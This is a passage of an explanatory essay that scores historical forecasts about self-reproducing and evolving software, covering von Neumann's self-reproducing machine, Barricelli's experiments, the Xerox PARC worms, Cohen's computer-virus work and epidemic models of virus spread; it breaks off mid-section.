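# How Well Early Predictions About Self-Reproducing and Evolving Software Have Held Up

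## What was forecast and how it is scored

A self-reproducing program makes working copies of itself. If the copies sometimes differ from the original, and the differences affect how many copies each one makes, a population of these programs can change over generations much as a population of animals does, without anyone rewriting them. People began forecasting the results before they had computers to try it on. Some expected a new form of life, some expected an epidemic, and others mainly hoped for software that no programmer knew how to write.

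Most of the forecasts date from between the 1940s and the early 2000s, so many are now old enough to check. They rested on several mechanisms: programs would copy themselves, the copies would spread from machine to machine, they would vary without help from their authors, they would grow more complex, people would breed them for useful work, and in time they would trade and act on their own behalf. These are best judged separately, because a program can copy itself faithfully for decades without evolving, and someone who was right about the copying may have been wrong about the rest.

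### Copying, heredity, variation and selection

In the 1970s the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three principles: individuals differ (variation), offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals (heredity), and different variants leave different numbers of offspring (selection). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* collects several exceptions that philosophers have since found. A variant can take over a population by breeding twice as fast, even if it has no more offspring per parent. A population that meets all three conditions can also stay at an equilibrium and not change. The three principles are still a good starting point for software.

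Nils Aall Barricelli, a physics lecturer from Oslo, worked out a very small case of evolution by hand on graph paper before he had the use of a computer. *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020) describes the rules. The world is a strip of squares, each either empty or holding a whole number. At every step, each number puts a copy of itself as many squares away as its own value, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative. For example, a 3 in square 10 puts another 3 in square 13. The new 3 behaves exactly like the old one, so the copying is also heredity. If square 15 holds a −2, its copy also lands on square 13. When two different numbers collide, the rules put some other number in the square, say a 7. This variation is heritable, because at the next step the 7 puts a 7 in square 20. Selection follows from the shortage of squares, because a number whose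 copies keep colliding leaves fewer descendants than one whose copies land on empty squares.

Barricelli was not satisfied with this because, he wrote, however many mutations occurred, the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers". The strip met every condition on Lewontin's list and still did not produce anything more complex, which is a reason to doubt any forecast that infers growing complexity from copying and mutation alone. Barricelli then changed the rules so that a number could copy itself only with the help of another number nearby. Clusters of numbers appeared that reproduced as a group, and over thousands of generations one kind of cluster displaced another.

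In both versions a number persists only by out-copying its rivals, and nobody sets it a goal, so this is natural selection in software. The alternative is a fitness function, a score written by a person to select which variants to keep and vary further. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) described something close to this when he proposed building a simple "child machine" and improving it by trial. The machine's structure would correspond to hereditary material, changes in it to mutation, and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. Turing expected this method to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause need not wait for a random change to fix it. Thomas Ray, the biologist who built a well-known world of digital organisms called Tierra, thought much less of scores fixed in advance, and called simulations that depend on them "dead ended,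 not alive". But Turing wanted a machine that could hold a conversation, while Ray wanted synthetic life, so a success for one method tells us little about the other.

The chapter *Self-Reproducing Machines* in Taylor and Dorin's book explains that a self-reproducing system always needs a suitable structure in a suitable environment to copy itself. In Barricelli's strip, the environment carries out nearly all of the copying, and a number determines only how far away its copy is placed.

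### The forecasters

The idea is older than the computer. In June 1863, less than four years after *On the Origin of Species*, the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press, a New Zealand newspaper. Butler argued that people were creating their own successors. He also noted that usefulness to people had shaped machines as natural selection had shaped animals, and Turing made roughly the same point 87 years later. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) traces the idea from there. Around 1867 Alfred Marshall, later an economist, told a Cambridge debating club about a machine that might build others like itself, with small accidental differences. The machines best at supplying themselves with fuel would last longest. George Eliot took up the theme in an 1879 essay. In 1929 the physicist J. D. Bernal predicted that artificial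 life would serve human purposes and that people would not let it evolve freely "except for experimental purposes".

John von Neumann and Barricelli then made this speculation more exact. By 1948, von Neumann had sketched a general design for a machine that builds a copy of itself from a stored description. Barricelli ran his evolving numbers on the computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton from 1953. Turing made his proposal in the same years, though he was mainly interested in intelligence.

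The subject also arose in computer security. In November 1983 Fred Cohen, then at Lehigh University in Pennsylvania, demonstrated a program that could install itself in other parts of a system. He called such a program a virus, and his definition covered programs that infect others with a "possibly evolved copy" of themselves, according to History of Information's *Frederick B. Cohen Coins the Term "Computer Virus"*. (In current usage a virus inserts itself into other programs or files, while a worm travels between machines without needing a host program.) According to Scientific American, the press of the mid-1980s mostly ignored viruses or treated them as an obscure theoretical problem. Spafford (1994), a computer security researcher, asked in an artificial life journal whether viruses were a form of artificial life.

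That journal's field took shape in September 1987, when Chris Langton gathered 160 computer scientists, biologists, physicists and others at Los Alamos National Laboratory for the first workshop on artificial life. The following spring, Langton predicted in *Whole Earth Review* that humanity would be able to create life by the end of the century. The roboticist Hans Moravec told the workshop to expect human-level intelligence in computers in 20 to 50 years, according to Yaeger's *Notes on the Artificial Life Conference at Los Alamos, NM* (1987). Attendance grew to about 340 at the second conference, in February 1990, with "quite a number of journalists", according to Yaeger's *Artificial Life II Conference Report* (1990).

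### The scoring scheme

To score a forecast one needs the claim, its date, and some statement of what would count as fulfilment. One also needs to know what the forecaster thought would bring the thing about, because a prediction can come true for reasons that never occurred to its author, and then it is poor evidence for the author's way of thinking. Five verdicts cover the cases:

- *Held*: the thing happened in time, and the predicted cause operated.
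- *Held by a different route*: the thing happened, but something else brought it about.
- *Failed*: the date passed and the thing had not happened.
- *Not yet due*: the thing has not happened, and the date still lies ahead.
- *Too vague to score*: the forecast has no date, or no test that could tell success from failure.

Many forecasts fall under the last heading, including some of the best known. Butler thought machine supremacy was "simply a question of time" but gave no date. He also allowed for both outcomes on whether machines would ever reproduce without human help, writing that this business "will remain always in our hands" and, later in the same paragraph, that the necessary organs "may be ultimately developed".

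Langton's forecast is too vague to score because he gave a date, the year 2000, but no usable test. The closest he came to one was "I'll recognize life when I see it", and he reported that many of the models shown at Los Alamos had passed and drawn spontaneous applause. By that standard, his forecast had come true before he published it, but it failed at the end of the century by a stricter standard, such as requiring programs to evolve as freely as animals do.

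### A worked example: Farmer and Belin

The physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin made a forecast much better suited to this exercise in *Artificial Life* (1990). They wrote that a new class of organisms was likely to emerge "within fifty to a hundred years". Humans would design the first ones, which would then reproduce and evolve into something else. They expected the organisms to be alive under any reasonable definition, and their arrival to be the most significant event since the emergence of human beings.

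Farmer and Belin gave more than one date for artificial life. Besides the range of fifty to a hundred years at the head of the paper, they wrote "within the next century" in one passage and the middle of the twenty-first century in another, provided that only a few conceptual breakthroughs are missing. They also offered what they called the easy answer, that it had already happened, in the form of computer viruses and genetic engineering. The range of fifty to a hundred years came from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. They wrote the paper for a symposium in his honour, and he had asked the speakers where their efforts would lead in that time. This range is still the fairest to use, since it appears at the head of the paper and includes the mid-century estimate. Counted from 1990, it runs from 2040 to 2090. The absence of such organisms can't count against the forecast before 2040, and would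 refute it only if it lasted until 2090.

The whole is therefore not yet due. Its parts are another matter.

| Part of the forecast | What would fulfil it | Verdict, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humans design the first organisms | People write the original program, or the artificial world in which it arises | Held |
| The organisms reproduce | Programs make working copies of themselves | Held |
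| They evolve beyond their initial form | Heritable changes that no person chose add up to a different kind of program, outside a purpose-built simulation | Not yet due |
| Their reproduction is partly under conscious control | People, or the organisms, deliberately change what the next generation inherits | Held for control by people; not yet due for control by the organisms |
| Their arrival is the most significant event since the emergence of humans | The organisms arrive, and the effects can be compared | Not yet due |

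Farmer and Belin get very little credit for the first two rows, because human-designed programs were already copying themselves between floppy disks in 1990, and the paper used them as its leading example.

Whether the forecast has come true depends mainly on evolution. Farmer and Belin listed eight properties of living things, including self-reproduction, a stored self-description, a metabolism, and parts that depend on one another. They judged that the computer viruses of the day had all eight except possibly stability under small changes and the ability to evolve. They thought the central problem of the field was probably making self-reproducing patterns robust enough to keep evolving. Their forecast was about software that evolves as freely as biological life, and nobody had documented such a program in the wild by December 2026. Counting any heritable change inside a simulation as evolving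 beyond the initial form would be too weak a test, because Barricelli had already met that standard in the 1950s.

The claim about conscious control is hard to reconcile with the claim about evolution. Lamarck believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during life, so that a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked young. Farmer and Belin imagined a giraffe that decides longer necks would be nice and edits the genes of its offspring. They expected people to do the editing at first, for commercial purposes, and the organisms to take over as they grew more intelligent. But if editing by people counts as evolution, then computer viruses had been evolving for years by 1990, and Farmer and Belin denied that viruses evolved naturally. The only consistent way to score the paper is to count changes that a person chose as conscious control and all other changes as evolution.

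The stronger claim about impact is that the advent of artificial life "will be" the most significant event since the emergence of humans. This is a prediction, but nobody can test it until artificial life exists. The weaker claim, that the impact "could be" larger than that of the industrial revolution or nuclear weapons, is too vague to score because no outcome would contradict it.

Farmer and Belin considered artificial life unavoidable "because of the economic incentives". If artificial organisms do appear by 2090, but as the descendants of a prank or an escaped research project, the forecast should be scored as correct, though with a different cause from the one they gave. Their forecast also covered engineered bacteria, life made from scratch in a test tube, and self-copying mining machines on the moon, so a microbe could fulfil it in 2045 and leave the question about programs open.

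### What scoring cannot settle

The forecasts people remember are not a fair sample of those people made. Marshall's paper stayed out of print until 1994. Taylor and Dorin found that Barricelli, who has a strong claim to be a founder of artificial life, is still little known in the field, whereas a quotation from Farmer and Belin opens their own book. Their earlier survey relied mainly on sources in English, and they acknowledge a possible bias towards dystopias. Sober remarks also spread less widely. Langton's promise of life by the end of the century appeared in a magazine, while Yaeger's observation about the 1987 workshop circulated at Apple in a memo accompanying some videotapes. Yaeger observed that nobody at the workshop had presented, or could even suggest, a truly open-ended system, one able to produce behaviour its programmer had not specified in advance.

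The forecasts are not independent either. Farmer gave the closing summary at Langton's workshop, and the 1990 paper acknowledges Langton's comments. When several members of one circle make the same forecast, its success or failure is closer to one result than to several. Some forecasters were also trying to start an argument. Farmer and Belin wrote that they had "intentionally been provocative" and that their vision might not be accurate. Holding them to every word is perhaps a little unfair, but their readers could judge only what they wrote.

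Hindsight is harder to correct for. Anyone who writes a test in 2026 knows what happened, and can make an old forecast look good or bad by loosening or tightening the test. For example, a looser test would change the verdict in the evolution row above from "not yet due" to "held". Taking the test from the forecaster's own text removes some of this freedom, but the text often allows two readings. When it does, scorers should give the verdict under each.

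## Programs that copy themselves

Copying is the easiest mechanism to assess, because a program either produces a working copy or it doesn't. It was also the first to be worked out mathematically, when no computer was powerful enough to run the result.

### Von Neumann's design

Von Neumann wanted machines complicated enough to solve hard problems in science and engineering, and according to Taylor and Dorin he saw reproduction and evolution as a way of getting them. Animals produce young as complicated as themselves and, over many generations, sometimes more complicated ones. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, von Neumann described a machine that could do the same. Machines seem able to make only simpler machines, because a machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and a machine that builds another must contain a full description of it, plus rules for using the description.

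The machine floats among an unlimited supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches and muscles that contract. It has three components, and it carries a description, which is a chain of symbols like a punched tape. Reproduction goes as follows:

1. The constructor can follow a description of any machine X and build X from the loose parts. It uses up the description as it goes.
2. The copier can turn any description into two identical ones. It does not interpret what it copies.
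3. The controller runs the copier, which leaves two descriptions of X. It then runs the constructor, which spends one of them on building X. Finally it fastens the remaining description to X and cuts the pair loose.
4. Von Neumann then let X be the constructor, copier and controller together. The machine now produces another machine of its own kind, with its own description attached.

If the copier makes only two copies of the description, the parent is left without one and cannot reproduce again. A third copy would leave the parent with a description.

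The design works because it uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as data. If the constructor had to build the description by following instructions, the description would have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, without end. Copying the description without interpreting it avoids this. It is also much easier than copying the machine directly, because the description is a chain with an order, while the machine's parts connect in all directions.

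Von Neumann also considered random changes to the description. The description can include an extra device, D, that plays no part in reproduction. A change to the part that specifies D produces offspring with a different D, and they pass the difference on. A change to the part that specifies the constructor, copier or controller usually makes the offspring sterile. He expected most random changes to be lethal.

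Von Neumann died in 1957 with a detailed design only for a simplified world, a grid of squares that each take one of a few states. The machine and its description filled about 200,000 squares. Taylor and Dorin report that the first implementation, with some simplifications, took another forty years, and that a full version from 2008 runs in a free program called Golly. Von Neumann had claimed that such a machine was possible and set no deadline, so the fair test is whether anyone could make one work. People did, using the mechanism he gave, so the verdict is *held*. However, his design left out fuel, energy and self-repair, so we can learn little from its success in software about machines that would have to find their own materials.

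Von Neumann also thought there was a critical size below which a machine can build only machines simpler than itself. Larger machines can build others that are equally complex or more so, and the process might become explosive. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of parts, if the parts were simple and came in one or two dozen kinds.

Von Neumann's claim about machines above the threshold has held up as a claim about what is possible. The design produces a machine equal to itself, and a lucky change to D could produce a more capable one. That doesn't establish how often such changes would occur, and Barricelli's plain numbers are a reason not to assume that they would. The physicist Freeman Dyson was more impressed, and wrote in 1979 that what biologists had learned about evolution since 1948 tended to confirm von Neumann's view.

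Von Neumann's complexity threshold is too vague to score. He admitted that nobody had a proper definition of complexity, and the critical size depends on what counts as a part. For example, one of Cohen's viruses was seven lines long, because the operating system carried out most of the steps. A critic quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* called universal construction, the ability to build any machine from a description, "absurdly overkill" for self-replication alone. Small self-copiers do not refute von Neumann, though, because according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he thought self-replication alone was trivial, since even crystals do it, and was looking for the least complexity that would allow evolution.

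### The worms at Xerox PARC

Programs were copying themselves between real computers long before anyone ran von Neumann's machine. In the early 1970s, according to *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982), Bob Thomas of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman wrote Creeper, a demonstration program that moved between computers across the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. A second program, Reaper, travelled the network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out.

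Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), which had more than 100 Alto computers on a local network, most of them idle at night. They thought of the building as one large computer "in search of a program to run". *Notes on the "Worm" programs*, an earlier report of theirs, dates from May 1980. The name "worm" came from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which a "tapeworm" program survives for as long as the network does. They considered Brunner's version far beyond what anyone could build.

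A PARC worm consisted of segments, each running on a different machine. To add a segment, an existing one sent a message to another computer to check whether it was idle. If it was, the segment requested a restart over the network and supplied its own program to load. The worm could not take over a busy machine, and the receiving computer's normal start-up procedure did much of the copying. The segments then exchanged status reports, and when one stopped reporting, the others added a replacement. To reassure their colleagues, Shoch and Hupp left out any code that could write to a local disk.

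They built five applications. The simplest worm did nothing except keep itself running, another displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building, and a third was an alarm clock that telephoned people at the time they had set. A fourth divided the work of drawing animated images among machines. The most practical one tested the network. Some pairs of Altos had trouble exchanging data, and finding those pairs required running a test on every machine at once, which would have been very awkward to start by hand. The worm loaded the test onto as many as 120 machines.

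Early in their experiments, Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running overnight on a few computers. In the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. If someone restarted one, the worm loaded itself again and the machine crashed again. Some of the computers were behind locked doors, and nobody could tell which ones still held a running segment of the worm. The researchers stopped it with an emergency message they had built in to make every segment quit, but this left 100 crashed machines around the building.

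Shoch and Hupp suspected that a copy had been corrupted on its way between machines, so that its start-up code no longer ran. If so, this was one of von Neumann's lethal changes. The new segments were sterile, but the surviving old ones kept producing more of them. Shoch and Hupp also found that worms could grow without any copying error. If someone disconnected the two halves of the network for a while, each segment of a two-segment worm could lose contact with the other and start a replacement, leaving two worms when the network was reconnected.

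To prevent further failures, the PARC researchers added more checks. Segments exchanged more information, a segment that repeatedly failed to receive reports shut itself down, and a separate "worm watcher" program could restrict or stop any worm that grew past a limit. After the test period, the worms ran without trouble until someone deliberately stopped them, in one case after more than a month. The PARC experiments showed that self-copying programs could do useful work, but could also fail in ways their programmers had not foreseen, even on a friendly network where every machine was included by agreement.

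### Cohen's experiments

Cohen wanted to show that viruses were dangerous. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses* (1984), he wrote that the idea came to him on November 3, 1983, for a weekly security seminar, and that Len Adleman thought of the name. The first virus took eight hours to write. Cohen then ran five trials on a Unix computer with its administrators' permission, timing how long the virus took to gain full rights over the system. The fastest trial took under 5 minutes, the average was under 30, and all took less than an hour. Cohen had expected to succeed, but the speed surprised him. Even users who knew about the attack became infected.

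Cohen ran only five trials, all on one computer, and as a precaution he carried out every infection by hand. The times therefore indicate how quickly ordinary program sharing could give an attacker access to an account with full rights, not how fast a virus would spread if left alone. In August 1984 Cohen began recording how users shared programs, this time without releasing a virus. He estimated takeover times ranging from 30 seconds to 48 hours, again with an average of 30 minutes. A small number of users accounted for most of the sharing, so protecting them would have slowed a virus greatly.

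In July 1984 Cohen tested a Univac 1108 computer with a security system designed to keep secret information from people without clearance. After 26 hours on a machine he had never used, he showed about ten people a virus moving from a lower security level to a higher one. The virus exploited no bug, because the security model allowed this movement. The result is stronger evidence than the times from the Unix tests for Cohen's main point, that the weakness lay in the policy and better programming would not remove it.

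Administrators mostly refused to allow further experiments. Those of the first system banned them as soon as Cohen announced the results, and a security officer at another site would not read his proposals. Others took the work more seriously. A declassified article from the US National Security Agency repeated his figures of 6 to 30 hours to write a virus, depending on the system, though that passage does not report any NSA test of them.

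Cohen concluded that viruses took only minimal expertise to write and posed a "widespread and fairly immediate threat". His claim about expertise held up. Ten years later the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev (1994), in *Are "Good" Computer Viruses Still a Bad Idea?*, noted that scanning programs had to carry search patterns for thousands of known viruses, and described the teenagers who enjoyed writing viruses. How easily viruses took over a computer is a separate question from how far they spread to others.

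### What the undecidability proof proves

In *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), Cohen also argued that no program can detect every virus. The proof has the same form as Turing's 1936 proof that no program can decide, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose there were a perfect detector, which always finishes and correctly reports whether any given program is a virus, meaning that it infects other programs. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself, infects other programs if the detector reports no virus, and infects nothing if it reports one. The report would be wrong in both cases, so a perfect detector cannot exist.

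The conclusion is certain, but it covers only a detector that handles every possible program, always finishes, never misses a virus and never raises a false alarm. It doesn't rule out a detector that flags every program, for example, which would miss no viruses but raise too many false alarms to be useful. Cohen pointed out that any particular virus can be detected, but that a virus can be written to evade any particular detection scheme. He also suggested accepting some missed viruses and some false alarms in order to catch most viruses.

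Cohen's definition of a virus also makes the problem harder than the one most users have. It includes a compiler, the program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, if the compiler compiles a new version of itself. Telling this apart from an attack requires judging what the user wanted, and an office can often do this with a list of approved programs, without solving the general problem.

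Even so, the abstracts of Cohen's papers sounded bleak. In the 1984 abstract, he called isolationism "the only provably 'safe' policy as of this time". In the abstract of *Computer Viruses* (1987), he wrote of the "infeasibility of viral defense in large classes of systems". Much later he told the University of Southern California's Viterbi School of Engineering that he had known scanners would not be an effective defence, because he could keep writing viruses that made them err or run forever.

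A policy can be worth having without a proof that it always works, and computer owners chose connection with imperfect protection over isolation. By 1994, Bontchev wrote, new versions of scanners came out about once a month, and he recommended scanners as one line of defence among several. If the pessimism is read as a forecast that detection would be useless in practice, it *failed*.

Cohen made a better forecast in the same paper as the proof. He expected that viruses and defences might coexist, each effective against only some of the other, and that the balance would shift as both changed. This forecast *held*. Bontchev described viruses that disabled anti-virus programs, and scanners that needed constant updating to catch new viruses. People did most of the adapting in these cases. Whether viruses could adapt by themselves is a question about mutation rather than copying.

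### The case for useful viruses

Cohen thought viruses could be useful. In his 1984 work he suggested one that would compress files to save space, and in 1991 he wrote a paper titled *A Case for Benevolent Viruses*. His main example was the maintenance virus, which would delete old files, clear disk space and check for errors, jobs that system administrators otherwise did by hand. According to IT World Canada's *Viruses*, Cohen also argued that most computers are idle nearly all the time, and that mobile programs could copy themselves into the unused capacity and work on very large problems in parallel. The programs would outlast the hardware they ran on. *Viruses Are Good for You* (Dibbell, 1995) brought the idea to a wider public in Wired magazine, and suggested that viruses might help people realise the full potential of the internet.

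Specialists in computer security mostly disliked it. Bontchev collected objections from an online forum about viruses, and four of them matter most.

- **Consent.** A virus changes other people's data without permission, which is illegal in many countries. If it asks permission each time, it interrupts whatever the computer is doing, and Bontchev gave the example of a hospital computer pausing for an answer while a patient needed urgent care.
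- **Control.** Authors cannot choose where a virus goes. It may reach systems that did not exist when they wrote it, and if they find a bug they have no easy way to recall the copies.
- **Waste.** Every copy takes up disk space, memory and processing time, even when one copy would be enough.
- **No advantage.** An ordinary program can do the same job without the risks of replication.

He then applied the objections to actual proposals. One virus encrypted the disks it infected to protect the owner's privacy, but it was practical only with its spreading switched off, which made it a slow but otherwise ordinary encryption program. Cohen's maintenance virus did much better, meeting most of the objections about consent and control. It entered only machines where an administrator had placed a particular file as an invitation, and copies that did too little work shut themselves down. However, anyone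 could forge such a virus because it carried no proof of its origin. The objection about waste also still applied, because each computer could already delete its own temporary files on a schedule, and sending copies of a program around the network to do it only added work.

Bontchev accepted that careful design could deal with consent and control. He sketched a system in which a company publishes a digitally signed virus, an administrator sends a signed request for it, and the nearest repository supplies it. The virus arrives as a complete program and does not modify other software. Such a system has little in common with a virus, since the owner asks for a named program and a server delivers it. The objection that replication has no advantage is therefore the strongest of the four, because every change that makes a virus safer also makes it more like an ordinary download.

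Bontchev's best working example was the updating of anti-virus software on company networks. When an employee's computer tried to log in, a program on the network checked its scanner and offered a newer version if there was one. Anyone who refused could not use the network. Part of the package copied itself to other computers, so it met Cohen's definition, but the companies selling it called it something like "centralized software update". Bontchev listed the PARC worm as a partial success and wrote that runaway copies had forced the researchers to stop. Shoch and Hupp reported instead that the worms became stable and ran for weeks. The PARC experiment is better evidence for useful self-copying than Bontchev allowed, though it took place in one building with one owner.

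Worms that repaired strangers' computers had none of these protections. In August 2003 the Welchia worm entered Windows machines, deleted the Blaster worm, which was then spreading, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for the flaw both worms exploited. It searched for new machines so heavily that it disrupted networks, and administrators had to remove it like any other worm. The objections about consent, control and waste all applied to Welchia, whatever its author intended.

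People kept proposing benevolent worms despite Welchia's faults. In 2008 Milan Vojnovic and colleagues at Microsoft Research proposed that software updates should spread from computer to computer, as worms do, instead of coming from central servers. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Benevolent Worms*, called this "a stupid idea" that "pops up every few years". In the same month WeLiveSecurity's *Worms and leeches* (2008) described the benevolent virus as "an old favourite" that anti-malware researchers generally regarded with distaste. Their distaste doesn't show that the idea is wrong. A distribution system that owners had agreed to would avoid the worst of Welchia's faults, but it would still have to work better than downloading updates from a server.

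Cohen's forecast has no date, and the verdict depends on what counts as a virus. By his own broad definition, compilers were already useful viruses in 1984, so the forecast *held* but predicted nothing new. In the ordinary sense, a useful virus would be a program that spreads by itself and does maintenance wherever it goes. No such program came into general use, so in this sense the forecast *failed* as a guide to the decades that followed. Maintenance did become largely automatic, but scheduled programs and central updates took over much of the work Cohen had wanted viruses to do, so the verdict on that part is *held by a different route*.

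## How far and how fast viruses and worms spread

A self-reproducing program can copy itself perfectly and still reach few machines. How far it spreads depends on how often people move software from infected machines to clean ones, and on how soon someone notices and removes the infection. From about 1990, forecasters predicted this spread in three ways. Some fitted a curve to the first few infection figures and extended it. Researchers at IBM modelled the balance between infection and removal. In 2002, a group of network researchers worked out how fast a worm could spread if nobody had time to remove it.

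### Extending the curve

Peter Tippett, a former biological researcher who ran the antivirus company Certus, held that viruses multiply exponentially, doubling in number at regular intervals. Kephart and White, two IBM researchers, summarised the theory in *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?* (1992). Under this theory, every virus would spread exponentially until it had infected about 20% of all computers, and more slowly after that.

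Tippett also forecast that most companies with 400 or more personal computers would suffer a virus attack once a month by the end of 1991, according to an Associated Press article reprinted in CuD's *Estimates on virus activity* (1991). His evidence was a telephone survey of 150 large companies and agencies, of which 26% reported an infection in January. IBM disputed the forecast in the same article, arguing that people shared software less widely than Tippett assumed.

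Tippett's forecast failed. IBM had been recording virus incidents among several hundred thousand PCs at large companies, counting one incident each time a virus got in from outside, however many machines it then infected. Kephart and White found that about one PC in 1,000 caught a virus from an external source in the last quarter of 1991. At that rate, a company with 400 PCs would have an incident every seven or eight months, and a company would need about 3,000 PCs to have one a month. IBM's sample was better protected than most, so this rate understates how often PCs in general caught viruses. But a survey of North American organisations by the market research firm Dataquest found that only 40% had met any virus in the third quarter of 1991.

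Kephart and White showed that an exponential curve with a doubling time of 4.7 months fitted their own data for the first three quarters of 1990 very well. Extended to the end of 1991, the curve predicted that incidents would grow 9.0-fold, but they grew only 2.5-fold. A straight line would have predicted the growth considerably better. The doubling time, which has to stay constant if growth is exponential, kept getting longer: 1.8 months in a Certus survey covering 1989 and 1990, four or five months in the figures for 1990, and 12 months in IBM's figures for 1991.

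Tippett also predicted, according to Tech Monitor, that viruses would affect up to 8 million PCs "directly or indirectly" within two years. The prediction is too vague to score, since "up to" allows any smaller number and almost any effect could count as indirect.

IBM's researchers also drew such curves. In *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers* (1994), Kephart noted that an exponential fitted the number of known viruses for the DOS operating system remarkably well. About 2,000 were known at the time, and extending the curve gave 10 million by January 2000. He urged readers to be very sceptical of that figure, but added that the total could easily reach tens of thousands even if the rate of new viruses levelled off. Three years later he and his colleagues counted a little over 10,000, with six more appearing each day. That pace would give about 15,000 by 2000, which roughly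 matches his cautious estimate and is lower than the curve's figure by a factor of several hundred.

### The Michelangelo warnings

The Michelangelo virus turned up in New Zealand in early 1991. It overwrote part of the hard disk of any infected PC started on March 6, the artist's birthday. This gave newspapers a deadline to report, and *Michelangelo fiasco* (Rosenberger, 1992) records what they printed and when.

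On February 11, 1992, Reuters reported an estimate of five million infected machines from John McAfee, whose company sold more antivirus software than any other. On March 3, Klaus Brunnstein of Hamburg University estimated that 15% of PCs in Germany, 25% in the United States and 30% in Britain were infected. By then, McAfee had lowered his own estimate to just over a million. According to Vice's *How the Michelangelo Virus Infected Us*, he later changed it to between 50,000 and five million, a range so wide that the true number was likely to fall within it.

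On the day, McAfee estimated that the virus had hit at least 10,000 computers. *1992 Michelangelo*, a later account, gives a figure of 5,000 to 10,000. The warning of five million therefore *failed* by a factor of 500 or more. AT&T, which had about 250,000 PCs, reported that two had lost data. If Brunnstein had been right about the United States, a company of that size might have had about 60,000 infected machines.

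McAfee's explanation, that people had taken precautions, has some merit. Customers emptied shops of antivirus software in the preceding week, and these purchases must have saved some disks. But the precautions also provide a test of the estimate, because they led people to search their PCs for viruses. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reports that searchers found an older virus, Stoned, about three times as often as Michelangelo. If five million PCs carried Michelangelo, some 15 million carried Stoned. That is very hard to reconcile with IBM's finding that one office PC in 1,000 caught any virus in a quarter. IBM had estimated before March 6 that ordinary hardware failures would destroy about as many hard disks that day as the virus would.

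The Associated Press pointed out afterwards that many of the estimates came from companies that sold antivirus software. This is a good reason to distrust them, but good forecasters sold it too, including IBM and Tippett. Two days before the virus's trigger date, Tippett told the AP that a user was more likely to spill coffee on the keyboard than to catch Michelangelo. IBM had the advantage of a count of infections from a known number of machines, which the largest estimates lacked.

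### Infection against removal

IBM's alternative came from the mathematics of disease. In its simplest version every computer is either infected or not, and any computer can infect any other. Let *i* be the share of machines that are infected, β the rate at which an infected machine infects others, and δ the removal rate, the rate at which owners find and clean infected machines. The infected share then changes over time as follows:

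di/dt = βi(1 − i) − δi

The first term is the rate of new infections. It rises as more machines carry the virus, but the factor (1 − i) limits it because copying a virus to a machine that already has it has no effect. The second term is the rate of removals. The outbreak stops growing when the two rates are equal, at i = 1 − δ/β. If δ is larger than β, that value is negative and the outbreak dies out.

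Suppose each infected machine passes the virus on at a rate of 0.12 a day. The result depends heavily on removal:

| Removal rate δ, per day | Infected share in the long run | Early behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 83% | Doubles every 7 days |
| 0.10 | 17% | Doubles every 35 days |
| 0.119 | 0.8% | Doubles about every 2 years |
| 0.13 | 0 | Halves every 69 days |

If owners clean 10% of infected machines each day (δ = 0.10), a virus that starts on one machine in 10,000 takes about a year to reach half its final level. Raising δ to 0.13 ends the outbreak, even though most infected machines still go uncleaned on any given day. Defenders can therefore stop a virus by removing infections slightly faster than new ones arise, without having to catch every virus or catch any of them quickly. Cohen's proof that no program can detect every virus doesn't rule this out.

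The antivirus developer Alan Solomon used the same equation in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, but added the assumption that people install a detector after an infection and later stop using it. He found that the detector did not have to be particularly good. Raising the chance of detection from 0.01 to 0.5 brought most of the benefit, since a mediocre detector takes only a little longer to find the virus than an excellent one.

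IBM's measurements agreed with the model on the main points. By 1995 IBM researchers knew of thousands of DOS viruses, but fewer than 10% had ever appeared in a real incident, and ten of them caused two thirds of all incidents. A threshold explains this well, because most viruses spread more slowly than people remove them and so die out. Kephart and White's *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) gives this as part of the reason. Well-prepared companies had about one incident per quarter for every 1,000 PCs, and this rate had hardly changed for several years.

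Better removal also reduced the spread of viruses inside companies, as expected. The average incident affected 3.4 PCs while the companies were still introducing antivirus software and central reporting. In 1991, with both in place, it affected 1.6, and the share of incidents involving more than five PCs fell from 12% to 2.5%. There was no comparison group, so other changes may have contributed to this large drop. Kephart and White concluded that viruses could no longer sustain themselves inside these companies without new infections from outside.

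### Where the simple model went wrong

But many viruses spread at a roughly constant rate for about a year and then levelled off at a very small share of the world's PCs. Kephart, Sorkin and colleagues acknowledged in *Fighting Computer Viruses* (1997) that the simple model could not explain this. To level off at 0.1% of PCs, a virus would need a removal rate equal to 99.9% of its infection rate. Dozens of viruses could not all have that ratio by chance, though one might.

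They blamed the assumption that every computer is equally likely to infect every other. In practice people exchanged disks with a few colleagues, who mostly exchanged disks with each other, so a virus kept arriving at machines that already had it. Simulations of such cliques produced slower growth and a lower final level of infection, but that level was still too high to match the data.

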